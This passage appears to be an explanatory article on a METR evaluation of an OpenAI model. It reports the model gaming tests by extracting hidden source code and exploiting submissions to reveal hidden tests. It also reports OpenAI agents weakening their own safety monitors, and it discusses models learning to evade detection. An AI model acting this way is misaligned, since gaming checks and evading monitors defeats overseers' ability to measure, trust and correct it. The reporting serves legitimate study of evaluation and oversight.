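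METR says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The resulting estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
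|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts a cheat as a failure. This could underestimate the model's skill, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as a success measures how well the model gets a passing mark, which is a different ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

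METR concludes that the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI rather than on these numbers. Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would show more directly what the model could do without them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

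METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. It might worry more about a future model with a much cleaner record, which could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a well-behaved model has a 95% chance of passing every check and one that is good at evading them has a 90% chance. A clean record then raises the odds that a model is well-behaved rather than evasive by a factor of only 1.06, so it helps little more than a CoinRun level with the coin at the end.

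According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its monitoring during internal coding work. The company could not yet say whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training is merely making models better at evading monitors, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
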